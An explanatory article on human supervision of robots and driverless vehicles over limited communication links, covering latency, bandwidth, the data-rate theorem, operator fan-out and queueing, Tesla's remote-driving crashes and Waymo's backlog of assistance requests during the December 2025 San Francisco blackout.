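# Human supervision of robots over limited communication links

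## What does supervising a robot over a link involve?

In remote supervision, a person watches a robot from another place and guides, corrects or stops it when necessary. A communication link connects them, usually by radio, sometimes by cable, and often by sound under water. People supervise delivery robots, driverless taxis, drones, submersibles and spacecraft this way. The supervisor sees only what the link carries and can intervene only if a command arrives in time. The safety a human adds therefore depends on the link as well as the human, and the robot must be able to operate safely on its own when the supervisor cannot guarantee safety.

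Remote operators supervise sidewalk delivery robots over ordinary mobile networks, for example. Serve Robotics, a Californian company whose robots deliver restaurant meals, says in its annual report, *Form 10-K* for 2024, that its operators use mobile connections and video. They help at road crossings and wherever a robot cannot cope with the conditions. On certain sidewalks the robots drive with nobody overseeing their movement, so one operator can handle several deliveries at once. Competitors are also moving toward autonomy. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reported that Coco Robotics was launching a model that drives itself instead of relying on remote human drivers, at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* gives a fleet of more than 3,000 robots and over 125,000 road crossings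 a day, which the company describes as fully autonomous. All three accounts rest on the companies' own claims.

### The control feed and its limits

Everything that passes between robot and supervisor makes up the control feed. Its downlink carries camera pictures, other sensor data and status reports from the robot to the office, and its uplink carries commands back. (Mobile-network engineers use the two words the other way round, because for them data go "up" from a device to the network.)

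The downlink, from the robot to its operator, carries far more data than the commands sent back. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, tested whether the mobile networks of Minneapolis could support remote driving of a research car. They found that one camera needed 8 megabits per second, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) needed 277 to 307, and commands needed 0.3. Public networks provide more capacity in the opposite direction because phones mostly receive data. On T-Mobile's network, the moving car could receive 526.7 megabits per second on average and send 77.7. A small robot that streams only compressed video needs much less capacity than a car with lidar, but the imbalance remains. *BYON* (2025) describes a farm trial in which people steered a stuck robot over a private network, and likewise identifies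 the limited capacity for sending data from the robot as the bottleneck.

The properties of a link that matter include bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second, and latency, the delay between an event and its appearance at the other end. Because of latency, an operator always sees the recent past. A robot moving at 13 miles per hour is already almost three meters beyond where a half-second-old picture shows it.

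Latency also varies, and engineers call the variation jitter. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote driving tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. This may be because a person can learn to steer ahead of a constant lag but not a changing one. Movement makes the variation worse. Fezeu and colleagues measured a rise of up to 85% in the delay of sensor data when the car in Minneapolis passed back and forth between radio cells in quick succession.

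Some data never arrive. Networks split data into small packets, and when packets are lost, the picture breaks up or freezes, or a command doesn't reach the robot. The network can resend a missing packet, but this adds delay. Supervision also depends on how much of the time the link is up. A link that works 99% of the time leaves a robot out of contact for six minutes of a ten-hour day. It matters a good deal whether those minutes come as hundreds of one-second gaps or as a single gap while the robot is crossing a road. When the robot and supervisor can no longer exchange data, engineers call this a lost link.

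These properties depend on one another. In the farm trial, stronger video compression reduced the delay but also the detail, and the operators could tolerate compression levels as high as 90%. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (Lucas-Estañ et al., 2023) found that a network could support more remotely driven vehicles only if each of them reduced its video rate. A delivery robot's picture may therefore get worse simply because other robots have arrived in the same street.

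### Forms of supervision

The required link quality depends on what the human is doing. The four common forms of supervision differ in how much of the work the robot does itself.

| Form | The human's part | The robot's part | What the link must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers the robot's movements directly | Turns commands into motor movements | Continuous video; low, steady latency both ways |
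| Remote assistance | Answers questions or suggests a course | Drives itself and controls its speed and brakes | A recent picture when the robot needs help; some delay is tolerable |
| Supervisory control | Sets goals, watches and intervenes | Closes its own control loops | Progress reports and occasional commands |
| Monitoring with a stop button | Watches and halts the robot | Everything else | A picture that reveals danger; a tiny command that arrives promptly every time |

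Teleoperation puts the link inside the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting that keeps a machine on course, so every correction has to wait for the network. The industry guidance that Fezeu and colleagues use allows 100 milliseconds for sensor data to reach the operator and 20 for a command to reach the vehicle. They cite studies in which people could generally steer a vehicle when the video delay was below 100 milliseconds, got rapidly worse beyond that, and found the task nearly impossible above 500. These figures are for road vehicles, and a robot moving at walking pace can probably tolerate longer delays. Even in teleoperation, the robot handles some of the control itself. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that measure the operator's body movements and map them onto the robot, whose own control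 loop then works out the commands for each joint.

In remote assistance, the robot makes fast corrections itself, so they don't depend on the link. The robot might stop behind an obstacle and send a picture, and the operator might suggest a way round. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car stopped in the vehicle's path, where a human can tell the vehicle whether the car is likely to stay or will soon be gone. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote-control concepts for road works, proposes that link problems do less harm in remote assistance because the vehicle keeps control of speed and braking. This holds as long as the robot can wait safely and the answer is still true when it arrives, but an answer such as "the road is clear" can become false within a second or two.

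Supervisory control is the broadest of these ideas, and its classic statement comes from underwater work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of submersibles and their mechanical arms, examined how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation, and considered models of how humans supervise semiautonomous systems. The term "supervisory control" was older, but the need for it was especially clear underwater, where a submersible without a cable could send back only sonar images or slow-scan video, a series of still pictures. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed helping the pilot by drawing the vehicle's predicted movement over the last picture received. In simulation, this gave good control under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

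The other solution was to move the control loop to the robot's end of the link. In a system from the same laboratory, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If it met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, returned and turned again. The operator started the sequence with one button and could interrupt it at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. A slow link delays the operator's next order and the report of the result, but the arm's motion stays stable because the feedback that controls it doesn't cross the link.

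Monitoring with a stop button requires the least manual input from the human but depends heavily on a reliable link. The stop command is very small, but the downlink has to show the danger early enough, and the uplink has to work when the human presses the button. Stopping may also be the wrong thing to do, for example when the robot is halfway across a road. Designers face the same problem when they choose a fallback action, which is what the robot does when it receives no usable command.

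A single robot may need several of these forms within a minute. For example, it might drive alone along the sidewalk, request help at the curb, and then need someone to steer it around a hole. A link that is adequate for answering the request may be useless for steering. The link needs to support the most demanding task the operator may have to do, at the place where the operator has to do it.

### The chain that every intervention must complete

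Suppose an operator in an office has the robot's camera picture on a screen, and a van starts to reverse out of a driveway across the robot's path. For the operator to prevent a collision, the following must happen in order:

1. The robot's sensors register the van.
2. The data reach the office and appear on the screen.
3. The operator notices the movement.
4. The operator understands that the van will cross the robot's path, and decides to stop the robot.
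5. The command reaches the robot.
6. The robot obeys and its brakes engage.

The intervention can succeed only if

**sensing + downlink + noticing + understanding and deciding + uplink + obeying < time available.**

The time available starts when the sensors could first register the danger. It ends before the collision, at the last moment when braking would still prevent it, because a moving robot needs some distance to stop. If any step doesn't happen, the intervention fails, however fast the others were. It can also fail when every step finishes in time, since the operator may misunderstand the scene or choose the wrong command.

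The network's share of the total delay can be small. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a passenger-car trial between the Hungarian cities of Zalaegerszeg and Győr in which a signal took about 30 milliseconds to travel out and back. Software and the actuators that move the controls raised the total to about 120 milliseconds, not counting the human's response time. *Introducing ROADS* separates technical delay from the time people need to reorient themselves and react. It also cites a warning by Cummings and colleagues that requiring a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds would be unsafe.

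In an invented example, the van will cross the delivery robot's path in three seconds and the robot needs half a second to brake, which leaves two and a half seconds. A machine delay like that of the Hungarian car would leave the operator almost 2.4 seconds to notice, understand and decide. That may be enough for someone who is already looking at the right part of the right picture, but not for someone who spends the next three seconds on another robot. Removing the network delay entirely would give the operator only about 0.03 seconds more.

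Average network performance is a poor guide here, because the van also needs supervision when the network is slow. Fezeu and colleagues found that streaming video from one camera over 5G was feasible in most scenarios, but they had safety concerns about the periods when video arrived most slowly, since a dangerous event can happen during one of them.

Designers can also increase the time available before harm becomes unavoidable, by making the robot slower or having it detect trouble earlier. If a robot halts at the curb and waits for permission, there is effectively no deadline, provided the curb is a safe place to wait. Much of the reason remote assistance tolerates poor links is that the robot can stop and wait for an answer.

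### Three restrictions that look alike from the office

When an intervention fails, the operator often says "I did not see it", but the causes can be quite different. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, comes close to separating these faults when it lists errors "caused by human supervisors, network connectivity or automation" among the company's uncertainties.

The link may carry too little data. The supervisor then sees the van as a blur in a coarse picture, gets an old picture, or gets none at all. More bandwidth, better radio coverage or less competition for the network would help.

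The person may also be unable to absorb everything the link delivers. Video of the van can arrive sharp and on time while nobody is looking at the screen. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, described supervisory jobs as requiring people to take in large quantities of information rapidly. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded where people looked while watching two robots with three camera views each. They draw on earlier research in which a view attracts attention according to how much it stands out, how likely the watcher thinks an event there is, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort the shift takes. They found that participants shared some gaze patterns, while others varied between people. The test was deliberately limited to two robots, so it can't show how large a fleet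 one person can handle, but it does show that six streams can arrive in full while the watcher's gaze moves among them. Extra bandwidth doesn't help an operator who can't keep up with the video already arriving, and it may make matters worse if it brings more.

In the remaining case, the robot or the fleet's software selects what to send. The link has spare capacity and the operator has time, but the software has classed the scene as ordinary and sends only a line of status, or nothing. This is common in request-driven supervision, where the human looks only when the robot requests it. In *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, Li (2019) reserves the top of his scale for systems that no longer need intensive supervision and consult a human expert when they judge it necessary. *FleetAgent* (2026) presents software that identifies which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator and explains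 their situation from compact messages instead of full video.

Filtering in this way saves both bandwidth and the supervisor's attention, but it makes what the supervisor sees depend on the judgment of the robot being supervised. If the robot is wrong about the van, it may also be wrong about whether to call anyone. In that case, even an attentive operator with a working connection would have no reason to look.

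## How much must reach the supervisor, and how quickly?

The capacity a link needs depends on what the person or computer at the other end doesn't already know. Keeping a familiar machine steady takes very little data, sometimes only a few bits per second, and control theorists can calculate the minimum exactly. Recognizing a van or a hole that nobody expected takes far more, usually a video stream of several megabits per second. In both cases, the data must also arrive soon enough to act on.

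### The data-rate theorem

In an unstable system, small errors grow unless something corrects them, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm. If a robot's position error doubles at every time step, and a distant controller has narrowed the robot's position to a one-meter range, that range will be two meters wide one step later. If the link then delivers one bit, meaning "left half" or "right half", the range shrinks back to one meter, so one bit per step is just enough to stop the uncertainty from growing. Two bits per step divide the range into quarters, so the uncertainty halves at every step and the controller can steer the robot back. Below one bit per step, the uncertainty grows without limit, whatever the control strategy.

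The same reasoning works for any growth factor. If errors grow by a factor *a* per step and the link carries *R* bits per step, the uncertainty changes by a factor of |a|/2ᴿ, which is below one only if *R* is greater than log₂|a|. A real machine can move in several ways at once, and its equations break down into separate patterns of motion called modes, each with its own growth factor. The link has to keep pace with all the unstable ones together:

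**R > sum of log₂|aᵢ| over the unstable modes, in bits per time step**

By the data-rate theorem, modes in which errors die out by themselves do not add to the data rate needed to stabilize a system. Nair and Evans proved the theorem for systems with random disturbances in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates* (2004), and Tatikonda and Mitter treated systems without them in *Control Under Communication Constraints* (2004).

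The minimum data rate can be small even for an unstable system such as an inverted pendulum, in which a motor moves the base of a light rod to keep a weight balanced on top. If the rod is one meter long, the tilt near upright grows at a rate of √(g/length) = √(9.8/1), or about 3.1 per second, so an uncorrected error doubles every 0.22 seconds. Over a time step of *T* seconds, the error grows by a factor of e^(3.1T). The base-2 logarithm of this factor is 3.1T/0.693, or about 4.5T bits per step, which is 4.5 bits per second for any step length. The pendulum's other mode dies out and requires no data. A rod a quarter as long doubles the growth rate, which raises the minimum to about 9 bits per second.

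These figures assume conditions that real links rarely meet. The system must be linear, meaning its response is proportional to the error, and both ends must know its equations. The sensor must encode its measurements optimally, the motor must push as hard as necessary, and every bit must arrive correctly and on time. "Stable" also means only that the error stays within some limit. A controller working just above the minimum rate might let the pendulum swing through unacceptably large angles, so practical systems use much higher rates.

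An adequate average rate isn't enough if too many packets are lost. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli and colleagues studied measurements that arrive either complete or not at all. The squared error grows by a factor of *a*² during every missed step, so its average stays bounded only if the probability of losing a packet is below 1/*a*². At ten measurements per second, the pendulum could lose half its packets at random and still meet this condition, but at two per second, a loss rate of about 4% would violate it. Mobile networks tend to lose packets in runs, which is worse than random loss at the same rate.

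The theorem doesn't cover hazards. A four-wheeled delivery robot standing on a sidewalk is already stable. An error in its estimated position doesn't grow, so *a* is 1, log₂ 1 is 0, and any data rate above zero satisfies the theorem. But someone or something still needs to notice the van reversing toward the robot. The van isn't a variable in the equations of the robot's motion, so the minimum rate for controlling that motion doesn't account for detecting the van.

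### Why telepresence takes megabits

Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues built a robot with two arms and a movable head. A person in another room can see, hear, touch and speak through it. In November 2022 it won the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition with a $10 million purse in which briefly trained judges operated the robots. Their paper, *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023), lists the data rate of every stream.

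| Robot to operator | Mbit/s | Operator to robot | Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cameras | 14.7 | Video of the operator's face | 5.7 |
| Arm feedback | 8.5 | Arm control | 4.9 |
| Hand camera | 5.5 | Positions of moving parts | 1.4 |
| Positions of moving parts | 4.1 | Audio | 0.4 |
| Diagnostics | 0.4 | | |
| Audio | 0.4 | | |
| **Total, counting each stream once** | **33.6** | | **12.4** |

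The downlink alone carries more than seven million times the pendulum's minimum. The two machines do different jobs, and the telepresence robot doesn't have to balance because it stands on a wheeled base. Part of the gap also comes from engineering choices, since nobody tried to find the fewest bits that could control the arms. The team even sent arm commands and audio twice, over two separate Wi-Fi bands, because these streams are especially sensitive to lost packets. With the duplicates, the radio traffic came to 34.4 megabits per second in one direction and 17.7 in the other.

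The video is already heavily compressed. The two main cameras produce about 495 million pixels per second, so 14.7 megabits per second leaves about 0.03 bits per pixel. Compression can reach that level because most of a picture can be predicted from neighboring pixels and the previous frame. The remaining data describe what the software could not predict, along with much detail that the operator will never need, though nobody can tell in advance which detail that will be.

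A warning, by contrast, can be very short. If the robot and operator had agreed on a list of 1,000 kinds of hazard and 1,000 positions for each, there would be a million possible messages, and one such as "van reversing, driveway on the left" would take 20 bits. But the robot could send that warning only after recognizing the van, and it could never report a hazard that was missing from the list. If the human is there to catch what the robot's software fails to recognize, the robot has to send the picture or a compressed version of it.

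### Delay and the move-and-wait strategy

The faster a situation changes, the faster late data lose their value. For the one-meter pendulum, a tilt error grows almost fivefold in half a second and about 110-fold in 1.5 seconds. A constant, known delay doesn't raise the theorem's minimum rate, because the controller can calculate the present state from the old measurement. But even small errors in that calculation grow just as quickly, so a real pendulum would fall over with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

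Delay can make continuous steering by a human operator unstable. The operator sees the vehicle too far left and steers right. The vehicle responds, but the screen still shows it on the left, so the operator keeps steering and overshoots. In the simplest mathematical model, the operator corrects at a rate proportional to the error on the screen. The corrections settle down only if the constant of proportionality, multiplied by the delay, stays below about 1.57. With a half-second delay, the operator can correct a one-meter error at up to about three meters per second. With a three-second delay, the limit is about half a meter per second, and faster correction makes the oscillation grow.

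William Ferrell studied how people cope with signal delay at MIT in the 1960s, when engineers were considering remote work on the Moon, where a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go out and back. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), he had people operate a simple mechanical hand with delays of up to about three seconds. They adopted what is now called a move-and-wait strategy. They made a small movement, then waited until the picture showed the result before making the next one. This kept the hand under control even with long delays, but it was slow. The total time was roughly the time the task took without delay, plus one delay and one reaction time for every pause. For example, a hypothetical task that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs ten separate moves would take at least 50 seconds with a three-second delay.

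Move-and-wait only works if the surroundings stay still during the wait. A bolt on a workbench will be in the same place three seconds later, but a remote driver in traffic can't pause to see the result of a steering movement, because the car and those around it keep moving.

Experiments with remote driving have found problems at much shorter delays. The studies that Fezeu and colleagues cite put the comfortable limit at about 100 milliseconds. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds worsened their driving. Varying the delay didn't consistently make their driving worse, which fits poorly with the view that people cope better with a steady delay. The drivers' task and speed probably matter as much as the delay, so neither figure is a universal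 safety limit.

Some delay figures are now available for real fleets. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long the delay was between their vehicles and their remote staff. The answers below come from his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
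| Waymo, centers in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the office, 80 ms to the vehicle | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The senator's office treats the spread as a sign that each company has set its own safety threshold, and cites Neumeier's 300 milliseconds as a point where remote driving can become dangerous. But most of these companies only give remote assistance, which tolerates more delay. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a driverless Aurora truck that gets no answer should make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The senator's office published his letter with the other companies' replies. In Waymo's reply, the average time from a vehicle's request to the human's answer is "a matter of seconds", most of which is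 not network delay. An extra tenth of a second from the Philippines adds little to that, so the total age of the answer is a more useful measure than network delay alone.

### The distance covered before braking begins

When a human drives a vehicle remotely, any delay increases the distance it travels before braking. Suppose the brakes engage 1.5 seconds after a hazard becomes visible to the camera. Half a second of that might go to the link and the machinery at both ends, and one second to the operator's reaction. In 1.5 seconds, the vehicle covers about 6.7 meters at 10 mph and about 44 meters at 65 mph.

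The braking itself comes on top. The figures below assume firm braking on a dry road, at 6 meters per second squared.

| Speed | Distance in 1.5 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 1.7 m | 8.4 m |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 15 m | 35 m |
| 65 mph | 44 m | 70 m | 114 m |

At 10 mph, the vehicle covers four-fifths of its stopping distance before the brakes act, so delay and reaction time matter more than the quality of the brakes. The distance traveled during the half-second link delay grows with speed, from 2.2 meters at 10 mph to 14.5 meters at 65 mph.

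Bandwidth also limits safe speed, because an operator viewing a coarse picture has to be closer to a hazard to recognize it. The main cameras of Lenz and colleagues' robot have about 15 pixels per degree of view. An object 20 centimeters tall would appear about 20 pixels tall on these cameras at 8.4 meters, the distance a vehicle needs to stop from 10 mph. At a quarter of the resolution it would be about 5 pixels tall, and an operator could easily take it for a shadow. By the time the vehicle is close enough for the object to look like an obstacle, it may be too late to stop. A designer who reduces resolution to save bandwidth therefore has to reduce speed or accept collisions with small objects.

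### Tesla's remote driving and its crashes

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, allows its remote staff to drive the cars, but only at low speed. The company told Senator Markey in a letter of March 26, 2026, that direct control is a last resort for moving a stuck vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated system grants access, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. The software checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands. Tesla did not say how long a picture or command takes to arrive.

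The cap makes sense given the arithmetic above, because an operator with a total delay of 1.5 seconds can stop from 10 mph within about two car lengths. Waymo set a much stricter limit for the one comparable tool it has described. A specially trained employee could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. According to Waymo's reply, nobody had used the tool outside training.

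Collisions have happened even at low speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires US companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Tesla's reports include three crashes in which a remote operator was moving the car.

The earliest of these crashes happened in Austin in July 2025. A car had stopped at the right side of a street and wouldn't continue, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* recounts from the filing that the remote operator took over, drove left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone suffered a minor injury that didn't require a hospital stay. The car had no passengers.

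In January 2026, again in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stopped and drove it straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the filing on a site that tracks robotaxis, gives a speed of about 9 mph and lists the damage as a scraped fender and tire.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While an operator was helping it out, it entered a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump". The speed was 2 mph and nobody was injured, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). Tesla's filing listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", a category it had not used in any earlier report, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’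 in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A search of the regulator's data by driver type would therefore have missed the other two crashes.

None of the three accounts gives the latency, the picture quality or the state of the connection, so it is only possible to make a rough guess at how far the link was to blame. At 9 mph, with a total delay of 1.5 seconds, the operator had to recognize the barricade from at least 7.4 meters away. A construction barricade is normally visible from much farther than that. Unless the picture was very poor or very old, this suggests that the operator didn't notice the barricade or misjudged the car's path. At 2 mph the car needs only 1.4 meters to stop, so delay is an unlikely explanation for hitting the stump. If grass was hiding the stump, a better link might not have helped either, although a driver in the car could have felt the ground change under the wheels.

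How risky remote driving is compared with the alternatives is also uncertain. Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in one doesn't show how often interventions go wrong. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Three of the 22 incidents that Tesla had reported by then involved remote operators, which is a large share if remote driving is as rare as the company says. But operators take over where the automated system has already got stuck, so they face harder situations than in an average mile of driving.

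Senator Markey had also asked the companies to describe every crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla's letter contains no answer to that question, although the first two crashes had already happened. It also doesn't give the date when the 10 mph limit took effect. If the limit was in force for all three crashes, it worked as designed, because the operators stayed below it and the damage was small. A car at 10 mph has about one-fortieth of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph. A speed cap can therefore limit the damage from an operator's mistake, but it can't guarantee that the operator will avoid the obstacle.

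### Is the network the main obstacle?

In *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, Varga and Haidegger describe a "teleoperation paradox": remotely operated machines are still rare in most fields after six decades of research, even though capable robots and fast networks are available. They dispute the usual explanation that networks are too slow and unreliable, arguing that 5G mobile networks can already meet the main requirements of most applications "under favorable conditions". They think performance now depends more on the operator's skill, workload and understanding of the scene, and on the design of the controls and displays, so further improvements to the network would bring diminishing returns.

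Their evidence includes a small experiment in which five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. The signal took less than 20 milliseconds to go out and back, with hardly any variation, yet performance still varied strongly with experience. Feeding forces back to the hand generally helped experienced operators, but novices struggled to interpret them. A good link is therefore not enough to ensure good performance. The experiment can't show that the link matters less than the operator, because everyone used the same link. Testing that would require varying both, and Varga and Haidegger describe their observations as preliminary.

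They also rely on *Still Not Solved*, a literature review in which Rea and Seo found that the operator and the interface still hold teleoperation back, especially for people without expert training. Rea and Seo searched for work on users and interaction, and left out studies that were mainly about engineering or about expert uses such as surgery and space. A search like this will find human problems, but it can't show that network problems are smaller, and Rea and Seo don't claim that it does.

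The results of the avatar competition support Varga and Haidegger better. The finalists all used the organizers' network, yet only four of the top twelve teams finished all ten tasks on their better day, in times that ranged from under 6 minutes to almost 25. Most of that spread must have come from the robots, the interfaces and the operators, although slow wheels and broken arms account for some of it. In a separate small test of the winning robot, using the same cameras throughout, operators took an average of 158 seconds to complete a task when the view was fixed, and 71 seconds when the robot's head copied all their head movements.

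The argument is weakest for remote driving. Varga and Haidegger's own table of requirements has the same limits as the industry guidance, 100 milliseconds to the office and 20 back, and it lists occasional long delays and the operator's awareness among the main obstacles. The typical delays that the companies reported to Senator Markey are all at least 100 milliseconds on the way to the office, and the worst cases are three to five times the limit. Those companies mostly built their systems for giving advice, so they may not have tried to meet the driving standard. But the figures come from working fleets on public networks, and they show that "favorable conditions" aren't the normal ones. Capacity is also a problem, because the table gives 20 to 80 megabits per second as enough for several streams of video and lidar, far less than Fezeu and colleagues needed for one lidar.

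The disagreement is partly about what counts as the main obstacle. In the earlier example, the van leaves 2.5 seconds for everything except braking. If the link has the same latency in both directions, May Mobility's typical latency would take up about a quarter of a second and leave the operator more than two. Better training and a clearer display would then help more than a faster network, as Varga and Haidegger say. The company's worst-case latency would take up a full second and leave 1.5, which may be too little for an operator who has to find the van on the screen first. Better training can raise average performance, but anyone who promises that a human will stop the vehicle in time has to allow for the slowest message.

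## How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot can work without help and how long a person takes to help it. If each robot drives alone for ten minutes and then needs ten seconds of advice, one person could in theory supervise 61 of them. Real fleets need more people than this because several robots may need help at once, sometimes for the same reason, and some of them then have to wait. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests from driverless taxis that some stood at intersections until a person was free to answer.

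### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, showed how to estimate the number from measurements of a single robot. They define neglect time as the expected time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling, is roughly

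**1 + neglect time / interaction time**

Suppose a delivery robot drives for 120 seconds between crossings and needs 30 seconds of help at each one. While it drives, the operator has time to help four other robots, so the fan-out is five.

Both times depend on the conditions. A higher performance threshold or a cluttered environment with many possible paths shortens the neglect time. A company that measures a fan-out of five on quiet sidewalks can't assume the same number outside a stadium. Averages are also unreliable for mixed fleets. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose three robots can each go 180 seconds without attention, a fourth can go only 20, and helping a robot takes 30 seconds. The average neglect time is 140 seconds, which suggests a fan-out of more than five. But if the operator helps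 any of the other three, the fourth robot's performance will fall below the threshold before the operator gets back to it.

Olsen and Wood define a robot's activity time as how long it can act effectively before it needs a new command. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) draws on their work to distinguish activity time from neglect time, which is how long the robot can be left unwatched. A robot might drive for an hour without a new command, but nobody would want to leave it unwatched near a school for that long.

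### Waiting and regaining understanding

An operator who switches to another robot first has to work out where it is and what is happening around it. If working this out takes ten seconds, each interaction in the example lasts 40 seconds instead of 30, and the fan-out drops from five to four. Crandall and colleagues point out that the robot's performance may keep falling during that time.

The formula also leaves out waiting, because it assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation. A standard queueing calculation can estimate the wait when driving and helping times vary at random around the same averages. With five robots and 30 seconds of help each, a robot waits an average of 37 seconds for the operator, although the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Adding the ten seconds of reorientation raises the average wait to 65 seconds. The robots then spend just over half their time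 driving, compared with the four-fifths predicted by the formula.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) measured such waits in an experiment with simulated drones. Each participant supervised four drones on a mission against ground targets, with one of four levels of automated help. Drones waited while the operator was reorienting, was busy with another drone, or hadn't noticed that they needed anything, and this last cause accounted for most of the waiting. Including these waits in the paper's model reduced the estimated number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. Even at the highest level of automation, where the software acted unless the operator objected, the estimate fell by 36%. These are predictions from a simulation, but they suggest that the simple formula gives an upper limit on how many drones one person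 can control.

Some interactions also take much longer than 30 seconds. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study by Scholtz and colleagues in which the average intervention in remote driving lasted 161 seconds. At that length, an operator could attend to four robots in turn only if each robot could manage alone for about eight minutes.

Nickerson and Skiena also examined what happens when robots need help in the same places. In their example, one operator has three vehicles that drive themselves except in traffic circles, where the operator must take over. If all three follow the same route, the operator can space them so that only one is in a circle at a time. If traffic can push them closer together, this spacing fails, and the safe solution is to send them through the city one at a time, so the operator gains nothing from the automation. If the vehicles can pull over before a circle, the operator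 can again drive them through the circles one by one. Fan-out therefore also depends on whether a robot has somewhere safe to wait.

### A remote-assistance center as a queue

Large fleets usually don't assign particular robots to particular people. A request goes to a shared pool and the next free agent answers it. The number of agents busy on average is

**requests per minute × minutes per request**

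If a company has 1,000 cars and 70 agents who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, the agents can answer 140 requests per minute.

| How often the cars send requests | Requests per minute | Agents needed | Result with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car every 30 minutes | 33 | 17 | Almost no waiting |
| Each car every 7 minutes | 143 | 71 | A queue starts to build |
| Each car every 4 minutes | 250 | 125 | The backlog grows by about 110 requests per minute |
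| All cars within the same minute | 1,000 | 500 | The last car waits about 7 minutes |

In the four-minute case, the backlog levels off because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. At that point, about 440 of the 1,000 cars are standing still, 70 of them with an agent and 370 in the queue. Each car stands for a little over three minutes every time it needs help. Most of the backlog builds up within ten minutes. The real result could be worse, because a stopped car can block others and cause new requests.

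A shared pool works well when the cars run into trouble independently. If each car averages one request every 30 minutes, random variation would rarely keep more than 30 agents busy, so a manager looking at months of records might conclude that 70 were far too many. But a storm, a power cut or a software fault can affect every car at once. If all 1,000 cars send one request in the same minute and none for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is still only about eight busy agents, even though cars block the street for the first seven minutes while 70 agents work through the requests.

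### The San Francisco blackout

The first outage began at about 9:40 a.m., according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power*. Just before 3 p.m., the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported that about 30% of San Francisco had no power. By 3:15, firefighters were fighting a fire at one of PG&E's substations. Traffic lights went dark over a large area where Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, was carrying passengers.

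Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote agent for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days after the blackout, says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had caused no serious trouble in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the post acknowledges "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that delayed the answers.

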